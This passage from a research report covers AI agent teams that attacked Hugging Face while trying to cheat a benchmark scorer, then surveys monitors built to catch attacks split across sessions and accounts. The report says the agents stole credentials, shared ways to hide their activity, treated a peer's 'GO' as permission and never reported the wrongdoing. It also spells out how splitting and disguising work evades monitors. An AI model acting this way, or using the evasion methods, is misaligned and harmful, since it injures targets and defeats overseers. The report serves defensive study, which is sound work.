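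There is much less evidence that they colluded against people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide from humans. Three to six agents considered alerting someone to the misconduct, but none tried. Failing to report misconduct is different from agreeing to conceal it. The wiki agents went further by sharing ways to hide their activity and working around a human moderator, but the moderator was responsible for the website, not for overseeing the agents.

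These findings depend heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out, and they may have missed subtler tampering in the transcripts.

### When nobody holds the plan

The plan to attack Hugging Face developed in messages among hundreds of agents that OpenAI had instructed to solve ExploitGym tasks. No operator or orchestrator had such a plan. The agents' message board held the fullest record, as the shared store does in other teams that have one, though it was incomplete because some agents also communicated elsewhere.

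When an operation has no central plan, stopping individual agents may not end it. The agent that started the board, for example, handed over its work before its budget ran out. Stopping many agents at once can be more effective. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped together, probably because of an outside process, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents had also found little there that helped them deceive the scorer, so the shutdown may not be the only reason for the drop.

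The data that agents leave behind can also be dangerous. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found stolen key material and code in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had not taken part in the original theft. An overseer therefore has to clean up shared storage as well as stop the agents that wrote to it.

Agents can also mistake one another's messages for permission. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized this was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The second agent had no authority to approve the action, but nothing on the board distinguished its message from a legitimate order. Records of delegation could help only if they showed whether a person had approved the task.

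### Traces that defenders can observe

Outsiders could study the agents' activity on public websites because the agents used those sites as improvised storage and message boards. Fetterman argues that the activity is fully traceable through public records and identifies three patterns that may also appear in deliberate attacks:

- The agents stored results where they would outlast a single run.
- Their requests came in bursts separated by pauses, a pattern that Fetterman links to the models' reasoning loops.
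- They gave themselves labels that can reveal how they had divided the work.

Labels were especially useful to investigators. The agent that started the July message board, for example, named itself after its ExploitGym task. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and had it search the web for similar names and repeated phrases (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)). An online group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites this way.

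These patterns are only leads, because ordinary automated programs also store results and work in bursts, and an agent can copy another's name. Fetterman notes that deliberate attackers mostly use their own infrastructure, which removes some of the traces that made the OpenAI agents easy to follow. The victim may still see the bursts and pauses but is less likely to find the messages that explain how the agents divided the work.

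### Why teams check less than single agents

The OpenAI agents often recognized that the attack was wrong, but none reported it. One considered reporting exposed credentials and concluded, "That's not my task." *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) examines a similar problem in experiments where every agent had a legitimate assignment.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the safety goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be too high:

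(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

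Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how safely a new team will behave.

Much of the teams' trouble in the sepsis experiment was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they discovered fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behavior explained less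 of the gap in the news experiment.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Peer review often failed to help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only with some models. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety was also unreliable.

Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and letting it change any part of the program helped more. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In the sepsis experiment, the combination raised the safety score by about 32 points over an ordinary team. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more, so it complemented the lead.

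All the teams used Claude models, and none of the tasks involved hacking. Their agents also failed differently, by keeping too closely to their assigned parts, while OpenAI's agents went far beyond theirs. Diffusion of responsibility may help explain why nobody raised the alarm at OpenAI, but it does not explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The remedy of appointing a safety lead also depends on somebody setting up the team. OpenAI could not have appointed one for a group it did not know existed. The July message board had leaders, but the most active one used its influence to organize the cheating.

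## The argument that watching one agent at a time is not enough

The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew what they were attacking and often wrote about it, so a monitor that read each one separately might have caught them. When a person directs a team, though, the orchestrator can give each subagent a narrow task and leave out the goal, so that no subagent's context mentions an attack. The argument that monitors therefore need to look beyond one context has three premises:

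1. The harm of an operation can lie in the combination of its parts.
2. Each part can look like ordinary engineering or authorized testing.
3. A single-context monitor reads one part and remembers nothing of the others.

Therefore, a single-context monitor can miss the whole operation.

The conclusion follows, but it applies only to operations in which every part looks ordinary, since the monitor could flag a single openly malicious part. Only experiments can show how often attackers manage to make every part look ordinary and what they give up to do it.

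### Where the harm lies

Job fraud is a simple example of harm that comes from a combination of requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so the provider had to consider many requests together to recognize the fraud.

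*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this kind of misuse formally. A user splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁, …, qₖ that together achieve h, though none does so alone. In the examples tested, k ranged from 3 to 13, with a median of 7.

Intrusions fit this definition less neatly because a single step may do the harm. Logging in with a stolen password, for example, is usually a crime in itself. But the monitor can't detect from the login alone that the password is stolen or that the owner never agreed to a test, because the evidence for both is elsewhere.

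Reading the sessions together will help if that evidence is in another session, but may not if the evidence is not in any session. For example, an attacker who has forged a letter of permission can show the same letter in every session, and the complete record will still look like an authorized test.

### Whether every part can look ordinary

Many of the techniques attackers ask for are poor indicators of how dangerous the attackers are. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk attackers used common techniques, such as targeted phishing emails and trying out stolen passwords in bulk, about equally often. Their sample included only accounts of people Anthropic had banned, so the comparison doesn't show how often honest customers make similar requests. But penetration testers have legitimate reasons to make many such requests.

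Some phases of an intrusion do look suspicious by themselves. In the same sample, the riskiest attackers were three to five times as likely as attackers in general to extract stored passwords from a system or install a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a web server remotely. Even a monitor with no record of the earlier steps can flag an agent that copies an entire customer database to an outside server. This is why Anthropic can block mass data theft one request at a time.

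Pramod and colleagues tested how much a monitor can learn from one message, using 582 conversations in which an agent carries out a harmful task in pieces and 583 harmless ones. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. So most of the harmful conversations contained at least one message that looked bad on its own.

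However, a 10% false-positive rate is very high for a provider. Among 50 attack sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, the monitor would flag 39 attacks and up to 1,000 harmless sessions, so its precision could be as low as 39 / 1,039, or about 4%.

The monitors also reacted to how harmful a conversation sounded, even when the agent did nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues created versions in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step. For all but a few models, monitors told to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

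Attackers can also try to make the suspicious parts of an attack look innocent. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested 26 kinds of attack on companies' AI agents, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session separately and caught all 26. When the sessions were better disguised, it caught only 14.

Spreading the work was not enough to defeat this judge, but spreading and disguising it together worked about half the time. Because the second result comes from only 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 35% to 71%, but even the top of that range is well below the original rate. The attacks were synthetic, and all the models in the test came from Anthropic, so other monitors might do better or worse.

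Memory alone did not solve the problem either. A second monitor, which read all the sessions in one long log, caught 13 attacks, down from 23. The main difficulty in this test was recognizing disguised work, which a monitor can fail to do even when it has the whole record.

### Four degrees of spread

How much a single-context monitor can read depends on how widely the attacker spreads the work.

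| Work spread over | What a single-context monitor reads | Who could connect the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of one conversation | The whole operation, if it reads the whole conversation | The monitor itself |
| Sessions of one account | One session at a time | The provider, from the account's records |
| Several accounts | One session at a time, from any of the accounts | The provider, if it finds some other link between the accounts |
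| Several providers | One session at a time, and only from its own provider | No provider by itself |

The argument mostly fails when a task is split across turns of one conversation, because the monitor has every part in its context. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, recall rose from 78% to 96% when the monitor read the whole conversation instead of one message.

The timing of the flags was much worse. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor first flagged a harmful conversation after the agent's first harmful step but before the goal was completed. The monitor that read one message did so in at most 33% of harmful conversations, and the one that read everything in at most 17%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag is better than a late one if the user is an attacker, but attackers and honest users look most alike during preparation,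 so a provider that acts on early flags will also interrupt more legitimate work.

If an agent clears its context partway through, as ARTEMIS does, the monitor no longer has every part in front of it.

An attacker can split an operation across sessions of one account just by opening a new conversation for each task. The provider could easily connect these sessions through the account identifier, but a monitor that judges each session separately doesn't use it.

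Attackers can use several accounts, either by opening extra ones or by stealing other people's. Anthropic describes suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks, including to attack other organizations. Even someone reviewing that account's full history would see the attack mixed with a real customer's work.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made an early case that testing models one at a time is inadequate, showing that people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe by itself. When the models come from several providers, one provider's model can therefore contribute to an attack without producing anything malicious.

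Real attackers use more than one provider. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted an attacker whom Anthropic also flagged. In another case, the users of a group of Chinese-language accounts worked on phishing automation with ChatGPT and planned to run it on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. These reports can't show how many such campaigns providers miss, because they include only the campaigns that someone has pieced together.

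### How much single-context monitors miss

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the shortfall for work spread across one account's sessions. They tested a monitor that judged each session separately on 336 cases, including attacks, failed attack attempts and ordinary chatbot conversations. The goal of each attack was either a phishing kit or an incendiary weapon. The monitor's alarms were correct 96.2% of the time (precision), but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks (recall).

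The high precision depends on the mix of cases. Isak and Dressman describe the set as balanced. If half the cases were attacks, the monitor's false-positive rate was about 1.8%:

0.446 × (1 − 0.962) / 0.962 ≈ 0.018

If only one case in a thousand were an attack, the same monitor's precision would be about 2.5%. Recall would stay at 44.6%, though that figure may be a little too low. Isak and Dressman seem to have counted failed attempts as harmless, which would leave only attacks that had got past the models' own safeguards. Those attacks are probably harder to recognize than the average attempt.

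They also tested whether spreading the work helps an attacker get past those safeguards. A model deciding whether to refuse is in much the same position as a single-context monitor, because it can consider only what is in its context. Across nine models and 1,080 runs, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over turns and 37.4% when it was spread over sessions. Because the tasks stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of spreading the work better than most.

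The averages don't show how much the models differed. Spreading the work made no meaningful difference against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman's scores for each part of the tasks also imply that GPT-5.6 Sol never met their standard for a successful attack with any method. At the other extreme, GPT-5 mini produced a fake login page in 82% of its phishing runs. Each combination of model, task and method had only 20 runs, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models.

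*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) examines work spread over several accounts. The researchers' agents attempted difficult capture-the-flag challenges while a monitor running on GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each agent was hacking or doing ordinary software work. At modest false-positive rates, the monitor caught nearly all the attacks split up within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over several accounts.

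That is the largest gap they report. Recall was between 30% and 80% lower than for various earlier kinds of agent attack. The monitor typically detected an attack confined to one conversation while the agent was still gaining access, but agents working under separate accounts could complete almost the whole exploit before it detected them.

Spreading the work explains only part of this gap, because the new attack also concealed the purpose of each subagent's task. One of the earlier attacks used an ordinary ARTEMIS team, which also divides its work, but the monitor caught it more often. This fits Azarafrooz's finding that a judge could recognize widely spread attacks until the individual sessions were better disguised.

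The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, is a small model from April 2025, and a newer one might recognize more of the disguised tasks. The attackers' models were not the latest either, so the experiment doesn't show whether monitors or attackers gain more as models improve.

### Whether subagents can work without knowing the goal

Concealing the goal could backfire on an attacker, because an agent that doesn't know what its work is for may do it badly. Isak and Dressman found signs of this when some of their attacks failed without any refusal, for example because an early step had gone wrong and later agents lacked the information they needed. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the work was spread more widely.

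Brown and colleagues measured how much concealment reduced the team's success on ten challenges. Their orchestrator ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that solved none of the challenges alone. The table shows how often the team succeeded with GPT-5.2 subagents, and how often it succeeded with a stronger orchestrator, GLM-5.

| Orchestrator | Alone | With subagents, purpose open | With subagents, purpose concealed |
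|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 40% | 37% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Concealment therefore reduced the attacker's success rate only slightly. Dividing the work further reduced it more. The gpt-oss-120b team succeeded 37% of the time with 10 subagents but 20% of the time with 20. An attacker who keeps splitting a task into smaller, more innocent pieces will eventually be unable to complete it.

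Withholding the goal from subagents might hurt performance more in a real intrusion than in a capture-the-flag challenge. A challenge is small and has a definite answer, so the orchestrator can check fairly easily whether a result is useful. In a large network, a subagent has to select which of thousands of details to report, and one that hasn't been given the goal may leave out the detail that matters.

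GLM-5 solved 90% of the challenges alone, and adding subagents with a concealed purpose brought no improvement. This suggests that someone who already controls a model that strong has less reason to risk sending work to a provider, and that concealment is more useful to an attacker whose own model can coordinate the work but is too weak to carry it out.

### More sessions, more chances to be caught

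Spreading an operation over many sessions also gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If a monitor flags each session with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it flags at least one of n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that flags only 5% of an attacker's sessions would still have a 64% chance of flagging at least one out of 20:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Brown and colleagues' second experiment shows why this matters. They hid the same kind of attack among harmless conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. By this measure, the single-context monitor did far better than its result of about one in five in the first experiment:

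| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.72% | 75% |
| 100 | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | 9.01% | 85% |

The false-positive rate is a more likely explanation for these differences than the background traffic, since a provider that accepts more false alarms can catch more attacks. The background traffic probably doesn't explain them, because a single-context monitor scores each conversation separately. The two experiments also had different setups, so the extra chances may not explain all of the improvement over the first experiment.

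The calculation above is too optimistic in one respect, because an attacker's sessions are not independent. If a disguise works in one session, it will probably work in similar ones, so the twentieth session may add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

Honest customers accumulate flags too. With a false-positive rate of 1% per session, and again assuming independence, a customer who runs 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag:

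1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A provider therefore can't treat one flag as proof of a campaign, especially for customers who run agents all day.

Even a correct flag may stop only one session, and tracing the others takes time (ten days for GTG-1002). The flag may also come after the attacker has what they wanted. Counting a campaign as caught at the first refusal therefore measures only whether a provider gets a lead, and the attack may still succeed.

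### What the target's defenders can see

An attack's effects reach the same network no matter how the attackers divide the work among agents. A company's security staff may see a scan, an unusual login and a large download together, even if three agents under three accounts carried them out. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents this way.

This is a good reason to worry less about the attacks that a provider's monitor misses, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches them. Hugging Face succeeded because it combined the effects of many agents' actions, which a single-context monitor cannot do.

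The target's defenders also have limits of their own:

- They may have little time. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers such as GTG-20006 can also quickly replace malware that defenders block.
- They see only what reaches their systems. They usually can't observe an attacker who is writing malware, drafting phishing emails or researching employees from public sources, although a provider might.
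- Each organization sees only its own part of a campaign. A company that stopped GTG-1002 on its network might not have learned that the group had other targets.

None of the experiments above included a network with active defenders, so they provide no estimate of how many attacks would get past both the provider's monitor and the target's security staff.

### How far the argument holds

The argument establishes that a single-context monitor can miss a divided operation, and the experiments show that this often happens. But the experiments don't support the stronger claim that such monitors can't detect divided operations. One monitor still caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Azarafrooz's judge caught every attack before the sessions were better disguised.

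Splitting an operation among agents weakens monitors that see only one context, by an amount that depends on the task, the models and how widely the work is spread. The loss can be close to zero when the whole operation is in one conversation or a part of it is openly malicious. It reached about 80% in the worst comparison, which involved disguised tasks and several accounts. The studies used different monitors, attacks and ways of counting success, so averaging their results would not give a meaningful estimate for monitors in general.

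## Monitors that judge several agents together

A provider can catch more divided operations if its monitor keeps evidence from one part of the work and uses it to judge the next. Researchers have built and tested such monitors for work spread over one conversation, several sessions of one account, and several accounts.

### Within one conversation

A cumulative monitor rereads the conversation each time a new request arrives. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* to catch users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The monitor judges step 1 alone, then steps 1 and 2 together, and so on, so it can stop the task as soon as the steps are harmful in combination.

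Chen and colleagues collected 4,634 tasks, including agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into innocent-looking steps. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. With carefully written instructions, a small, cheap model acting as the monitor had a defense success rate of 93%. It did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's filtering model, Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90% and delays by half. Mixing many unrelated tasks into the conversation did not defeat it.

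Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these figures are weak evidence about current attacks. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a more recent comparison, a misuse-monitoring benchmark that tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversations. Some conversations contain split tasks from Chen and colleagues' collection, and others contain prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

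The table compares five of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. As before, a timely flag is one raised between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

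| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, prompt injections | Split tasks with a timely flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Passages that another model call picked out | The quoted passages | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |
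| User and tool messages so far, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | Whether the user has a harmful goal | 0.95 | 0.51 | 14% |

Chen and colleagues' approach still works well on split tasks, but on prompt injections it is no better than guessing. The harmless injection conversations also contain the planted instructions, which the agent refuses to follow, so a monitor that judges only how harmful the incoming text sounds cannot distinguish an agent that obeyed from one that refused. Rereading the whole conversation while judging the agent's latest action works on both kinds of attack and also improves the timing.

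The benchmark supports Chen and colleagues' claim that monitors that are cheap to run can be enough. On split tasks, the two monitors that reread the whole conversation still had an AUC of at least 0.90 when they ran on a model with 2 billion parameters. However, a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

Rereading becomes expensive in long sessions. If a conversation has n messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads this many messages in total:

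1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

That comes to 55 message reads for 10 messages and 5,050 for 100. A monitor that read each message once would need only 100 reads for 100 messages. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, for example because a monitor need not run after every message.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that avoids rereading the conversation. It reads the model's internal calculations at each token and updates a summary of fixed size, so the work per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The comparison favors the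 probe somewhat, because its developers had trained it on about a million labeled passages, while the text monitor was a general-purpose model. But the work shows that a provider can monitor a whole conversation with little computation. With the probe on its own graphics processor, the monitored model's output speed fell by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

A company that runs a whole team of agents could also treat the team as one conversation. Pramod and colleagues describe how to merge the agents' messages in order of time so that a cumulative monitor can read them, and suggest the orchestrator's log as the natural place to watch. They did not test this proposal, and it doesn't help a provider whose customer runs the orchestrator elsewhere and sends only the subtasks to the provider's model.

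### Across the sessions of one account

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, connects an account's sessions by recording what the account has obtained so far. It starts from an expert-written list of components that attackers might need, such as a form that captures passwords. The experts also decide which components each category of attack requires.

After each session, a language model reads the agent's output and marks each component as 1 if the agent produced it and 0 if not. Magnet then joins the sessions with a logical OR, which gives a 1 if at least one session has a 1. Suppose the list has five components, A to E, and an account has four sessions:

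| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If one category of attack requires A, B, D and E, this account has three of the four, or 75%. A provider with a 75% threshold would flag the account after session 4, although no single session produced more than two of the required components. Neither the second session nor the repeat of A raised the percentage. Investigators can also see which components triggered the flag, and those are easier to check than a single score.

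Magnet ignores the reasons a user gives, because a user can invent them. This makes it harder to mislead with a cover story, but Magnet also can't distinguish an honest penetration tester from an attacker who produces the same components.

Isak and Dressman used the 336 cases from their test of the per-session monitor to compare Magnet with that monitor and a third detector. The third detector picked the 20 messages from an account's history that most resembled descriptions of attacks, then judged them together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the differences in their results come from how they combined the evidence.

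The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the per-session monitor, this gives:

2 × 0.962 × 0.446 / (0.962 + 0.446) ≈ 0.61

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
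| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from considering the sessions together, which both of the other designs also do. Magnet's recall was only 3 percentage points higher than that of the detector with 20 messages, or about five more attacks caught if half the cases were attacks.

The 20-message detector follows a design by Azarafrooz, who tested a version that keeps the 50 most informative fragments. On Azarafrooz's small set of attacks, that version was the only design whose recall held up after the sessions were better disguised. The full-log judge did worse, even though the log fit easily into its context. A judge can therefore do better with well-chosen fragments than with the full log.

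F1 also makes Magnet look better than it might in practice. If half of Isak and Dressman's cases were attacks, Magnet's false-positive rate was about 3.6%, twice the per-session monitor's 1.8%. That difference hardly affects F1 when attacks are common. But if only one case in a thousand were an attack, the per-session monitor would have the higher F1, at about 4.7% compared with about 4.0% for Magnet, even though Magnet would still catch far more of the attacks. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1.

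Magnet's record never shrinks, which helps it catch slow attackers but counts against busy honest customers. Suppose each session of a web developer has a 1% chance of producing each of the four required components, independently. After n sessions, the chance that the account has a particular component is p = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that it has at least three of the four is:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

This rises from about 0.3% after 10 sessions to 53% after 100. A provider could let old components expire, but it would then miss attackers who work slowly enough.

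Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down into components. Their cases included no complete network intrusions, and the harmless cases are little help in estimating how often Magnet would flag professional security testers. The detector also links sessions only by user ID, so an attacker with several accounts would have a separate record for each.

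### Across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related work across all accounts, without knowing in advance who owns them. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the agent's context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar numbers.
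3. The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster, a group of similar contexts from any account. It adds the context to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious contexts from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow the request.

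Suppose the provider refuses a request at a score of 0.9 and reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Requests from three accounts in a cluster score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The ordinary monitor would allow all three, but their scores add up to 1.7, which triggers a review.

Clustering past transcripts makes it fast enough to compare them with new requests in live traffic. If each embedding has d numbers, comparing a new request with N past transcripts takes about d × N multiplications, while comparing it with the centers of M clusters takes about d × M. With a million transcripts in 2,000 clusters, that is 500 times fewer multiplications per request, though sorting the clusters by similarity adds a little work. Regrouping all the transcripts from scratch would be far slower because the work would grow with the square of N.

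The slow review is rarely needed. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor, and most of the extra delay came from the remaining 1%.

The baseline for this monitor was the set of single-context results from Brown and colleagues' second experiment, described earlier. The researchers tested it on 50 divided attacks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations from coding agents and web chatbots. Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from judging several contexts together rather than from a stronger model.

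| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 2.72% | 75% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 2.35–3.09% | 81–87% |
| 100 | Single-context | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 1.47% | 66% |
| 100 | Single-context | 9.01% | 85% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 4.30% | 85% |

The cross-account monitor did better in every comparison. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the share of campaigns it caught was 11 percentage points higher at the same false-positive rate. To catch 85% of campaigns, it had to refuse less than half as many harmless conversations.

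It also caught attacks earlier. At the larger volume of traffic, Brown and colleagues' measure of the harmful steps an attacker takes before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. This measure treats a missed campaign as one caught at the very end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. An attacker may still achieve a lot in 25 steps.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The figures above show that the monitor's performance fell as traffic grew, but they don't clearly show the advantage narrowing, because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic volumes. With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor caught at least 81% of campaigns while refusing at most 3.09% of the harmless conversations. With 100, it had to refuse 4.30% to catch 85%. One likely reason is that more harmless conversations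 fall into the same clusters as the attack. A large provider's traffic would probably contain many more than 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, so these results are probably optimistic.

Six testers spent two months making more than 100,000 attack attempts under 1,159 user IDs, and Brown and colleagues used the results to improve the monitor. They found that it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), because people reused versions of the same trick across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer.

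Brown and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. They simulated the traffic and used capture-the-flag challenges rather than real intrusions as the attacks. The monitor's rules forbade all such challenges, although many people solve them to learn or to train for defensive work. In practice, a provider would need to separate attackers from security students and professionals, which is harder than separating hacking exercises from ordinary programming.

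### False alarms in realistic traffic

Brown and colleagues' larger test had, for example, 27,200 harmless conversations for 272 harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a monitor would wrongly flag 1,360 of them:

27,200 × 0.05 = 1,360

If it also flagged all 272 harmful conversations, its precision would be about 17%:

272 / (272 + 1,360) ≈ 0.17

This is the highest precision possible at that false-positive rate, because every missed attack lowers it further. The same calculation with Brown and colleagues' measured rates shows how much a wider view helps:

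| Monitor | False-positive rate | False alarms | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-context, 85% of campaigns caught | 9.01% | 2,451 | 10% |
| Cross-account, 85% of campaigns caught | 4.30% | 1,170 | 19% |
| Cross-account, 66% of campaigns caught | 1.47% | 400 | 40% |

The cross-account monitor halves the false alarms without losing any campaigns, but most of its flags would still be wrong. A provider could reasonably use those flags to decide what to investigate, but not to ban accounts automatically.

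A false-positive rate measured in one kind of traffic may not apply to another. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in their main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the same threshold. Among 27,200 harmless conversations, the first rate would produce about 1,480 false alarms and the second about 150. The highest possible precision would be 16% at the first rate and 64% at the second. A provider whose customers mostly write ordinary software would therefore have a much easier job than one that serves many security companies.

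Traffic also changes over time, which can make a monitor's thresholds inaccurate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines this problem for model extraction, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. Thresholds set in early weeks to produce false alarms 5% of the time did not keep to that rate in later weeks. Recalculating them from the previous four weeks fixed the problem for groups of 100 accounts but not for groups of 500. A monitor that considers more accounts at once may therefore need more frequent and careful adjustment.

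In the same study, a test that compared whole groups of accounts caught most campaigns that sent prompts from a narrow, machine-generated dataset, while monitors that examined one account at a time caught none. At a 1% false alarm rate, the group test caught 80% of campaigns that used one set of math problems. Intrusions are more varied than math problems, so they may be harder to detect this way.

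### Working outward from a confirmed account

Investigators can avoid many false alarms by starting with an account they already know belongs to an attacker and looking for others connected to it. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score how likely two sessions are to come from the same campaign. The setting is a company whose agents receive planted instructions from an outside attacker, but linking separate sessions is a similar problem.

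For each pair of sessions, they compare the order in which the agents used their tools, including how they reacted to errors, and the writing style of the prompts. The final score is a weighted average:

score = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of style

Park and colleagues also considered the timing of actions, but gave it no weight because it didn't improve results on their calibration data. The combined score had an AUC of 0.82, while monitors that judged sessions separately were close to guessing when the researchers adapted them to this task. The test was synthetic, with 70% harmless sessions, 15% isolated attacks and 15% sessions from larger campaigns.

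An AUC of 0.82 means that 18% of unrelated pairs score higher than a typical pair from the same campaign. A set of 1,000 sessions contains 499,500 pairs, so about 90,000 unrelated pairs would rank above a typical match. If investigators already have one confirmed session, they need to compare it with only the other 999, and about 180 unrelated sessions would rank above a typical match. Those are still too many to ban automatically, but a small team could review them.

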